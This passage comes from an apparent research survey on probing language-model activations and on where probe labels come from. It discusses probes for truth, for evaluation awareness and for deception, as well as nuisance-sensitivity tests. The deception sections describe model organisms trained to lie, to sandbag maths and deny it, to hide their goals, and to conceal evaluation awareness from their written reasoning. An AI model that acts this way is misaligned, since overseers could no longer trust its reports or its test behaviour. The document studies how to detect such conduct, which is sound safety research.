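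The bottom two rows of the table matter most for easy-to-hard transfer. A probe trained directly on lists of five cities reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the truth of those statements, but the probe trained on the easier task couldn't detect it well. The harder statements in this study were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the poor transfer. The truth direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

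Other recent studies also find that probes transfer selectively. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of probes from different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and that only aligned probes transferred. However, it generously counts any angle above 60 degrees as nearly perpendicular. In a 70-billion-parameter model, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer among five types of truth, but probes trained on one kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on those five.

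More varied training data helps. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on every domain did well on all of them, so one direction can work for many kinds of truth. But this doesn't test the probe on a domain left out of its training. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes on a held-out dataset. Training on three other datasets at once improved accuracy by 23 to 42 percentage points in three of the models, but by at most about 5 points in the much older GPT-2 models.

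Building a labelled dataset also requires choosing which statements to include. *Inside-Out* (2025) warns that models often assign low probability to false statements invented by researchers, so a probe may learn how likely a statement is instead of whether it is correct. The paper did not test this possibility.

### Assumptions in the pairs, the prompt and the loss

Researchers still have to judge what to look for when they train a probe without labels, and much of that judgement goes into the pairs. If the two answers are "positive" and "negative", the probe should find sentiment, and if they are two topics, it should find the topic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even CCS needs data with clear positive and negative cases. A probe trained with labels can find a feature even if it is weak. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent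 Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) explains that CCS works only if the intended feature is the most prominent difference within the pairs, so the researcher has to write a prompt that makes it stand out.

The normalisation also assumes that "yes" and "no" are correct about equally often. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the "Yes" texts are true, their average is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. If 99% are true, the average is 0.98, so the true texts end up at 0.02 and the rare false ones at −1.98. The variance of this number drops from 1 to about 0.04, so another feature can easily be more prominent. If all the "Yes" texts are true, the difference between true and false texts disappears.

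In practice, unbalanced training data doesn't always make CCS and PCA perform worse. Canavan and colleagues found that, as expected, both methods did much worse on maths problems when every solution in the training data was correct. But to the researchers' surprise, both did as well as on balanced data, or better, when every solution was wrong.

The loss penalises a probe for being uncertain, which assumes that every statement is either true or false. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, and wanted the political judgements to get scores in the middle. Every method that used no labels for the task was about as confident about the political claims as about the maths. Their summary, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, reports that one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

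The same difficulty would arise with king safety. A researcher could pair "White's king is safe" with "White's king is not safe" and require the two probabilities to add up to 1. But one player may call a king safe when no attack is under way, and another only when no attack is possible. Both definitions satisfy the rule, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

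## Awareness, wellbeing and deception in language models

Researchers can test a truth probe on statements they already know to be true or false. Nobody has comparable examples for whether a language model recognises that it is being tested, how it is faring, or whether it is trying to deceive someone, because the correct label depends on the model's own state at that moment. Researchers have instead taken labels from the instructions they gave the model, the reasoning it wrote, its ratings of itself, and properties they deliberately trained into it.

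### Announcing an evaluation in the prompt

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use, so researchers want to know when a model recognises a test. They can't tell from the source of the prompt, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request or suspect a test when a real user asks something strange. They can't rely on asking the model either, since the question itself could make it suspect a test.

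Many researchers instead contrast two sets of prompts, with wordings such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". The probe's weights are

w = (average activation for evaluation prompts) − (average activation for ordinary prompts)

These labels record what the researchers told the model. They are certain in that sense because the researchers wrote the prompts, but a model can process a sentence without treating it as true.

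Noël, who reversed a trend with model size by rewording such prompts, also compared the resulting directions. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use to get 36 directions, all built on the same task texts. Two directions with the same wording, built from different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions with different wordings. Noël attributes 27% of the directions' variance to what all the wordings have in common, 40% to the wording of the announcement and 32% to the wording for ordinary use.

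This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the probe's score to compare models. The reliability of such a comparison is

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(k·n))

Here M is the variance between models, W is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I is the corresponding variance for test items, and R is the remaining error. The comparison uses k wordings and n sets of test items. For four models of the Qwen2.5 family, one wording and one set of items gave a reliability of 0.018, where 1 would mean a comparison free of error. Adding items could raise this to at most 0.021, but adding wordings could raise it to 0.54. Even under a favorable assumption about how much the models differ, reaching the conventional level of 0.80 would take about nine wordings, and most studies use one. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, but the reliability was at most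 0.263 in any of the three families Noël examined.

The evaluation examples in the usual test set are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary examples are real user requests, so a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with shuffled labels, which should carry no information about evaluation. Their scores were 70% to 116% as far from chance as the scores published for four models. A good score on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects a model's recognition that it is being tested.

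### Reasoning traces labelled by a judge model

Another labelling rule uses the reasoning trace that many language models write before they answer. The trace sometimes includes a remark that the question looks like a test. A judge model can find these remarks and turn them into labels.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a probe on Qwen3.5-27B to predict remarks in its reasoning about being tested. They collected reasoning traces on 800 prompts and used GPT-5.6 Terra to label them, without giving it the prompts or answers. One label was for noticing that a question looks like a test, and the other was for inferring that the user intends to evaluate the model. The researchers used the first sentence of each remark as a positive example, and sentences of similar length and format from traces without any such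 remark as negative examples. They recorded the activation just before each sentence began, so the probe had to predict the remark before the model wrote it.

One of the researchers checked 50 traces by hand and agreed with the judge on 47 about whether they showed any sign of awareness. They agreed every time about test-like questions, but the researcher confirmed only 14 of the 18 traces that the judge had flagged as showing suspicion of the user's intent. So the judge labels what is written in the traces fairly accurately. But a model may notice a test without writing about it, and the labelling rule counts these cases as negative.

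Models may often recognize an evaluation without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Researchers would therefore conclude that awareness had fallen if they relied on the traces, but that it had risen if they relied on the models' answers.

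### A model trained to mark its own awareness

Donnelly and colleagues wanted labels that don't depend on written remarks or on a later question, so they trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to signal awareness of evaluation with a section sign (§) in its answer. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained property a model organism. The team first trained this one on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional series of models that add the sign whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The team then used edited traces to train it to stop writing about evaluation in its reasoning while keeping the sign in its answer. The judge found no remark about a test-like question in about 87% of the marked responses it examined.

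The sign depends strongly on what the prompt states about evaluation. It appeared in 5.0% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but in 94.3% when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. It appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in 0.1% when the prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated.

The researchers trained ten probes on the original model, two for each kind of remark, with one made by subtracting averages and the other by fitting a classifier. They then used the probes to predict which of the organism's responses would contain the sign. The table gives each probe's median AUROC over four sets of prompts, computed from activations just before the reasoning begins.

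| Source of the labels | Subtracting averages | Fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of contrasting prompts | 0.485 | – |
| 4 of those pairs | 0.553 | – |
| 1 pair from Anthropic | 0.555 | – |
| 1 pair from the researchers | 0.445 | – |
| Remarks about a test-like question | 0.642 | 0.477 |
| Remarks about the user's intent | 0.519 | 0.542 |
| Either kind of remark | 0.661 | 0.635 |

The best probe scored 0.79 on real conversations and 0.85 on a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.51 and 0.53 on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness. On real conversations, all four probes from contrasting prompts scored below 0.5. The probe from 16 pairs reached 0.93 on the reasoning tasks, but the first word of the prompt in those tasks ("Answer" or "Make") predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. As a control, the researchers tested 12 neutral directions. The 95th percentile of their scores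 had a median of 0.69 over the four sets, slightly above the best probe's median. Two other interpretability methods were also unreliable.

These low scores count against the probes only if the sign reliably indicates awareness, which is doubtful. For the second round of training, the researchers kept responses to benchmark questions only if they contained the sign, and responses to real users only if they didn't. This teaches the model to mark prompts that look like benchmark questions. The training data therefore ties the sign to the source of the prompt, which Donnelly and colleagues consider inconclusive as a label.

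The organism's behaviour fits this explanation. Where the original model had remarked on a test-like question, the sign appeared in 72.4% of the organism's responses, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. But where the original model had suspected the user's intent, the sign appeared in only 10.6% of responses, compared with 23.7% elsewhere. A probe could therefore correctly detect the model's suspicion of the user's intent and still fail to predict the sign.

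Adding the direction from the 16 pairs to the activations raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on real conversations from 14.8% to 0.9%. Yet the same direction predicted the sign no better than guessing on three of the four sets. Perhaps the direction represents an explicit statement that an evaluation is taking place, which the model can act on, whereas the sign normally depends on the format of the question.

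### Self-ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity

A model's answers about itself can also serve as labels. For example, Anthropic has asked its models to rate their own sentiment on a numerical scale in its welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 ten-turn conversations with another language model playing the user.

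The labels for the probes came from instructions. To build the wellbeing probe, the researchers had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions, once when instructed to be happy and once when instructed to be sad. They took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions and adjusted for how much each activation varies. The other probes contrasted bored with interested, distracted with focused, and impulsive with planning.

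For the self-report, they asked the model after each turn to "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9", or the equivalent for another state. They removed the question and answer before the conversation continued. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its rating would be 7.4.

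Over the ten turns, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding probe scores fell. Only impulsivity rose on both measures. The two measures were also only weakly related within a turn. Even in the combinations of model and state where the association was significant and positive, the probe's score on the preceding response explained only 2.0% of the variance in the rating, compared with 13.6% for its score at the start of the answer to the rating question.

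The rating question itself seems to change what the probe measures. Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe's score at the start of the model's answer to that question with its score at the start of the model's reply to the real next message, and found a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, which didn't mention feelings, shifted the score by the same amount, so the shift isn't evidence that the model was examining its own state.

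### When a probe and a self-report disagree

Neither the probe nor the rating is ground truth, so a disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the probe's score correlates with the true state at a, the rating correlates with it at b, and their errors are unrelated, then the two measures correlate with each other at a × b. An explained variance of 2.0% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. One measure could therefore be good and the other poor, with a = 0.9 and b ≈ 0.16 or the reverse, or both could be mediocre, at about 0.37 each. This excludes only the possibility that both are good measures of the same state.

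Agreement between the model's rating and the probe reading can also be misleading. The later probe reading uses the activations at the start of the model's answer, and the model computes its rating from those same activations. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. Using ratings to label these activations would then have the same weakness as using a model's own answers as labels for truth.

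Other results give more specific reasons to doubt the ratings. A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In one model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. This evidence relies on the probes, but the researchers also compared ratings with each other. A model's ratings of itself had associations of 0.31 to 0.44 with its ratings of "the assistant" and 0.27 to 0.38 with its ratings of the user. A good self-report should distinguish better between the model and the user, unless the conversation affects both in much the same way.

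The evidence for the probes is also limited. When the researchers added or subtracted a probe's direction, a judge model could usually tell which response expressed more of the state, with a median accuracy of 82%. Instructing a model to respond happily also raised its wellbeing score. But both tests concern how responses read, and Martorell and Bianchi accept that the probes may measure expressed feeling. This is likely, because the probes' labels come from responses written to sound happy or sad. A subdued reply to a grieving user could lower the wellbeing score while the rating stayed high, and both could be accurate measures of different things.

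The ratings are at least somewhat related to what the probes detect. Moving the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The researchers compared these changes with the effects of 20 random directions in two of the smaller models, where four of the eight probes had a larger effect than any random direction. Within the range tested, larger models' ratings didn't match the probes' earlier scores any better than smaller models' ratings did.

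### Dishonesty on instruction

Instructions also provide the simplest labels for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple facts combined with instructions to be honest or deceptive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who replicated this work in *Did you lie?*, explain that the training texts leave out the last five words of each fact and that the probe learns from the activations just before the cut. The label therefore depends on the instruction, not on whether the finished sentence would have been true.

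Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

The labels may also cover more than deception. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. A model that follows an instruction to be dishonest is arguably also playing a part, so a probe could separate the training examples by detecting pretence.

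### The belief and intention behind a deception label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To label a response as deceptive in this sense, a researcher has to claim that the model intends the listener to believe something it does not believe itself.

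Intention is hard to establish because simpler processes can produce the same behaviour. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may whine at the door just because whining has got it let out to play before, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues consider a model that researchers had trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice to be more like the dog than the poker player. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to change what the listener seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes too.

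Role-play also makes it hard to label a response as deceptive. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a guard at a secret facility and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the guard's rigid posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist would, rather than lying itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on a similar scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot that can hide its use of inside information from its boss.

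A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be wrong.

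A deliberate falsehood may not be meant to deceive. In an earlier version of one test, the prompt contained a question about viruses, a statement that the user would build a bioweapon with the correct answer, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so to obstruct the user. A rule that labels every knowingly wrong answer as deceptive would include these open refusals.

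Researchers can often assume what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer what it believes from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure about both its wants and its beliefs. Smith and colleagues think that there may sometimes be no fact about exactly which belief a model has. If so, better measurement alone wouldn't settle how to label the belief in those cases.

Cooney and colleagues study lies, which they define as statements that the model believes to be false. This definition doesn't require showing that the model intends to mislead, but it still assumes that the model has a belief about the statement. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for confusing ignorance with deception. Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lies using only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This excludes most cases of ignorance, but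 not cases in which the instruction to lie changes the model's belief.

Reasoning traces give clearer labels when a model writes that it intends to deceive. But as with evaluation awareness, they can miss cases, because a model may deceive without writing about it. If researchers label all such cases as honest, they can't tell whether a detector is detecting deception or only written intentions to deceive.

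### Models trained to lie

Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may have learned only to say it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

They therefore trained 13 organisms from two Qwen models. Some assume that the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English and deny doing so. For the test data, they kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

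Because the training had included the reasoning itself, they also tested whether the belief affected new kinds of tasks. For example, they asked for a sentence to be translated into French, where the grammar reveals the speaker's gender. Like the forced positions in Hex, this task tests for the information without asking about it. The organisms from the older Qwen model showed the intended behaviour in 60% of such cases and those from the newer one in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

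Cooney and colleagues then compared how well several detectors recognised prompted and trained lies. The table shows median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted → trained | AUROC: prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
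| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The drop to 0.52 makes the first probe look worse than it is. Its AUROC is 0.75, so it still tends to score lies higher than honest answers. But its threshold comes from ordinary responses and probably puts most lies and most honest answers on the same side.

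Fine-tuning isn't the only reason for the low scores. When the researchers gave the original models the gender-secret instructions in a prompt, the first probe still did little better than guessing, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is a more likely cause of its lower score on the trained organisms.

A judge model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. The labelling rule and the judge therefore relied on the same text.

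Probes did better on a different set of model organisms. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes distinguished eight models' lies about their own hidden goals from honest answers about other goals with a median AUROC of 0.91. The models' self-reports also reached 0.91, so the probes had no overall advantage over asking the models. On one organism that underperforms at maths, four kinds of probe all scored only 0.60 to 0.64. Both studies trained probes separately for each organism, so training them that way doesn't explain why the results differ.

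### Whether results from trained models carry over

Researchers who train a property into a model must still show that the training worked. Smith and colleagues point out that this takes the same kind of evidence as finding out what an ordinary model believes. Training on invented documents, which Donnelly and colleagues also used, sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Cooney and colleagues add that the method is partly circular, because researchers can only show that a trained model is lying if they can detect the lie in some setting. They therefore can't use models that hide a belief everywhere.

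A detector's success on a model organism is weak evidence that it will work on models that learned to lie in some other way. Cooney and colleagues trained their organisms on responses originally produced using a system prompt, and they warn that the trained models may still resemble a model following a prompt. Deception that emerged at another stage of training could have a different internal form. They think current detectors are far from supporting high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, but that a detector could still help auditors find misbehaviour even if it only responds to something correlated with lying.

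A probe's failure on a model organism should generalize better if the organism is an easy case. Donnelly and colleagues argue that their organism is one, because it relies on conspicuous cues and openly signals its awareness. But this argument holds only if the organism signals the same kind of awareness that the probe is meant to detect, and for suspicion of the user's intent the two apparently differed. Cooney and colleagues' comparison between prompting a model to keep a secret and training it to keep the same secret is more informative, because it helps distinguish a probe that can't detect this kind of lie from one that stops working after fine-tuning.

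The French translations are among the best evidence that an organism has the property it was trained to have, because the belief affects a task that doesn't mention it. But they show only that the organism often acts on the belief. To label a particular denial as a lie, Cooney and colleagues had to rely on the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

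## Tests that separate a concept from what its labels track

In Klein's restaurant example, one probe outputs T (praise for the service) and another outputs T + 0.5N, where N is praise for the food. Both have a perfect AUROC, as would a probe with any other weight on N between 0 and 1. A researcher can tell the two probes apart by rewriting only the opinion of the food, because this changes only the second probe's output.

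Probes have scores on different scales, so Klein compares them by

nuisance sensitivity = (average change in score when only N changes) / (average score when T = 1 − average score when T = 0)

A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the concept would. The denominator comes from examples in which the nuisance is equally common in both classes. For T + 0.5N, the two averages are 1.25 and 0.25, so the sensitivity is 0.5/1 = 0.5. If 90% of the reviews that praised the service also praised the food, and only 10% of the others did, the averages would be 1.45 and 0.05. The sensitivity would then be calculated as 0.36, understating the probe's sensitivity to the nuisance.

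### Editing only the nuisance

Klein ran this test on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings. In the restaurant reviews, the target is the opinion of the service and the nuisance is the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is the person's gender. The other two settings use Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance is negation in one ("doesn't work" becomes "fails") and use of the first person in the other ("Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend").

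Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset, and a language model produced the rest. An edit can easily change more than it should, as when someone rewriting a complaint about the food also softens the remark about the waiter. Klein showed both versions of each text to two judge models, without indicating which version was edited or which attribute was supposed to change. An edit counted only if both judges marked the nuisance as changed and the target as unchanged, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the nuisance, and the judges also had to rate the opinion as equally strong in both versions. The judges accepted 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the food edits.

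Measured against human labels for the restaurant reviews, the filter rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the pairs it accepted were correct. It also rejected half of the good edits. Klein then planted two kinds of change in accepted Amazon edits. At most 8% of the reversed opinions got past both judges, but 16–18% of the changes in an opinion's strength did.

Any edit disturbs the activations a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved a score by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the classes. But the placebos were smaller changes than the crowd workers' rewrites, so they may underestimate the effect of editing alone on the restaurant reviews' scores.

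### Probes with the same accuracy

In each setting, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes, using seven layers and several methods, on data where the target and the nuisance matched in 90% of examples. The table includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Accepted edits | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
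|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 86 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 1,451 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment, negation | 834 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment, first person | 736 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For some of the Qwen probes, rewriting only the food part of a review moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. This result comes from just 86 filtered pairs of texts, but it doesn't depend on the filtering, since the most accurate probes looked more sensitive on all 210 food edits.

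More accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and the model. Checking only that the score responds to the target concept would not have revealed the problem either. When only the opinion of the service changed, every near-best restaurant probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, as it should, but the probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

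### Why the training examples matter

In the two Amazon settings, the probes' sensitivity comes from the association between target and nuisance in their training set, whether or not that association exists in ordinary reviews. Among ordinary reviews, 64% of negative ones contain negation, as do 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both, at 66% and 68%. Yet after training on examples in which target and nuisance matched 90% of the time, the median sensitivity was 0.12–0.17 for the first person and only 0.05–0.06 for negation.

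The simplest kind of probe, which subtracts one average activation from another, makes the mechanism easy to follow. Let u be the change in the activation when a review praises the service, and v the change when it praises the food. In the correlated training set, 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones contain v, so the difference between the averages is

w = u + (0.9 − 0.1)v = u + 0.8v

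If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, a food edit moves the score 0.8 times as far as a service edit. In a balanced training set, half of each class contains v, so v cancels out and w = u. Klein found a similar result in a simulation with artificial activations, where sensitivity rose from about 0 with balanced training data to about 0.75 with 90% agreement.

With balanced data, the language-model probes also lost most of their systematic sensitivity. In the biographies and both Amazon settings, the average shift for the most accurate probes was at most 0.08 of the gap in either direction. Shifts varied more in the restaurant reviews, from 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen. The median probe there had an average shift of only 0.07 because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, its scores moved by 0.25 on average.

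If u and v point partly the same way, even a probe with w = u responds to food, and balancing the examples can't remove this second source of sensitivity. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine similarity between u and v was 0.65 to 0.83. Choosing weights perpendicular to v can partly avoid this, and the fitted classifiers did better than the subtracted averages. But a researcher who sees only the accuracy has no reason to look for the overlap. In the simulation, more overlap made the ordinary probes much more sensitive but changed their accuracy by at most 0.03.

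### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Researchers usually keep the layer and settings that give the best accuracy on a development set. Klein instead tried choosing the probe that did best on examples where target and nuisance conflict, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. This method requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. On the restaurant reviews with Qwen, the sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.54, and the AUROC fell by 0.012. Klein then added probes trained after removing the direction in which activations with and without the nuisance differ. Choosing from all the probes in the same way lowered the sensitivity to 0.34, and the AUROC fell by only 0.007.

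AUROC fell by a similarly small amount in the other main settings. The drop was larger in an extra experiment on toxic comments, in which the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. With Qwen, sensitivity to the nuisance fell from 0.43 to 0.15, but AUROC dropped by 0.034. In correlated data the nuisance helps to predict the label, so a probe that ignores it loses some accuracy. But the most accurate probes had a worse fault, which was that they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

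Performance on conflicting examples is useful for choosing among reasonable probes, but it is a poor definition of a good probe. A probe that outputs −N would score perfectly on them, even though it measures only the food, with the sign reversed.

Klein calls the claim "narrower than 'probes are invalid'". Each setting tests a single nuisance, so a probe that passes may still depend heavily on another. The experiments used only linear probes on two fairly small models. Outside the restaurant reviews, only language models checked the edits. Two further models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as having garbled the text. The test also concerns only what a score tracks in the text, so it doesn't show what the language model does with the information.

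### A nuisance test for king safety

The following experiment is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher has trained a probe on experts' ratings of how safe White's king is, and suspects that the probe partly tracks material. Players often give up material to attack a king, so king safety and material may well be related in real games.

The researcher collects positions in which both kings have castled on the kingside, and adds or removes a white pawn on the a-file, far from the kings. A program can confirm that the material has changed. Two strong players check that king safety hasn't. They see both positions in random order, without knowing the purpose, and say whether White's king is equally safe in each. The researcher discards a pair if either player sees a difference, or if Stockfish's mobility or threats score changes noticeably. As a placebo, the researcher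 moves the same pawn forward one square, which changes the board but not the material.

Next, the researcher assembles a pool of positions in which safe and unsafe kings are equally likely to come with extra material. If safe kings average 3.0 on the probe and unsafe ones 1.0, the gap is 2.0. If an extra pawn raises the score by 0.5 on average, the sensitivity is 0.25 of the gap. If the placebo moves the score by only 0.02 of the gap, the probe probably responds to material as well as king safety.

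Using Stockfish's king-safety formula in place of the two players would be quicker, but the test would then check only whether the probe departs from the formula. Choosing the nuisance also takes judgement. Many players would say that a king is safer once the queens are off, so by their definition removing the opponent's queen would change the target, even though a program can make that edit without changing anything else. The queen's presence is a nuisance only if king safety is taken to depend on the pawns around the king alone.

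### Training on different examples

A researcher who can't think of a likely nuisance can still change the examples and see whether the result holds. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. They trained vectors for 32 concepts, most of them everyday objects, on two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of vectors predicted the labels in their own dataset well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

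The explanations of the network's decisions also differed. Dogs appeared to be important for recognising a corn field with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences cause the explanations to differ.

A low cosine similarity alone doesn't prove that two probes measure different things. If two numbers in the activation are always equal, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on them are perpendicular but make identical predictions. It would help to test each vector on the other collection's pictures, and to compare vectors from two halves of the same collection, as Noël did for evaluation prompts. Ramaswamy and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on angles. They used a standard method to name 123 of the network's neurons, and 60 got very different names from the two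 collections. One neuron was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. A collection can supply only the names it contains, which may account for some of these cases.

The choice of examples is one of several that can change a result. Noël also rebuilt a published probing method in 12 ways, all consistent with its description. The versions differed in details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other source.

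For king safety, a researcher could train one probe on grandmasters' games and another on computers' games, then test each on both. A drop in accuracy on the other kind of game would be a reason to look for a nuisance variable, but wouldn't identify one. Accuracy could also drop because the labels mean something different in the new positions, as may have happened with knight outposts in Chess960.

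With pictures, a researcher can also check which parts of the image contribute to a score. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) developed a method for this in *Probing the Probes*, and they likewise conclude that accuracy is an unreliable sign that a vector captures its intended concept. A vector for dogs, for example, should respond to the dog and not to the grass. The same check on a chessboard might show whether a king-safety score comes from the squares around the king.

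### Training on a second labeller

A researcher could also keep the positions and change who labels them. Suppose experts A and B both rate king safety, and each rating is the sum of a shared part with variance 6 and an individual part with variance 4. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the ratings correlate at 6/10 = 0.6. The researcher then trains one probe for each expert and calculates three more correlations, which depend on what the layer encodes.

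| What the layer holds | A's probe and A's ratings | A's probe and B's ratings | A's probe and B's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared part | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1 |
| All three parts separately | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first row, it makes no difference whose labels the researcher uses. The probes have found what the experts agree on, and whatever is peculiar to either expert is missing from the layer or can't be read by the probes. In the second row, the layer contains enough information to imitate both experts, and the result depends on whose labels the researcher uses. As with the ingredients of Stockfish's threats score, this can't show which expert's weighting the network uses, if either.

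The same comparison works with two engines that have hand-written formulas for king safety. In both versions, the shared part may still include a shared mistake.

The first row also shows why a probe's score can exceed the labellers' agreement with each other. The probe correlates with each expert at 0.77, although the experts correlate with each other at only 0.6, because the probe contains neither expert's peculiarities. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does not account for this when it suggests that its probes were approaching the limit set by label noise. Those probes predicted which of two AI responses people preferred with 60–62% accuracy, on a dataset where annotators reportedly agree about 63% of the time.

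Suppose instead that every annotator gives the consensus answer with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.63 when q is about 0.755. A probe that always gave the consensus answer would match 75.5% of an individual's labels, well above what these probes achieved. The limit on a probe's accuracy would be as low as 63% only if annotators were unanimous about some pairs of responses and answered at random on all the others. The actual limit is probably between these two figures, so the probes may have had plenty of room to improve.

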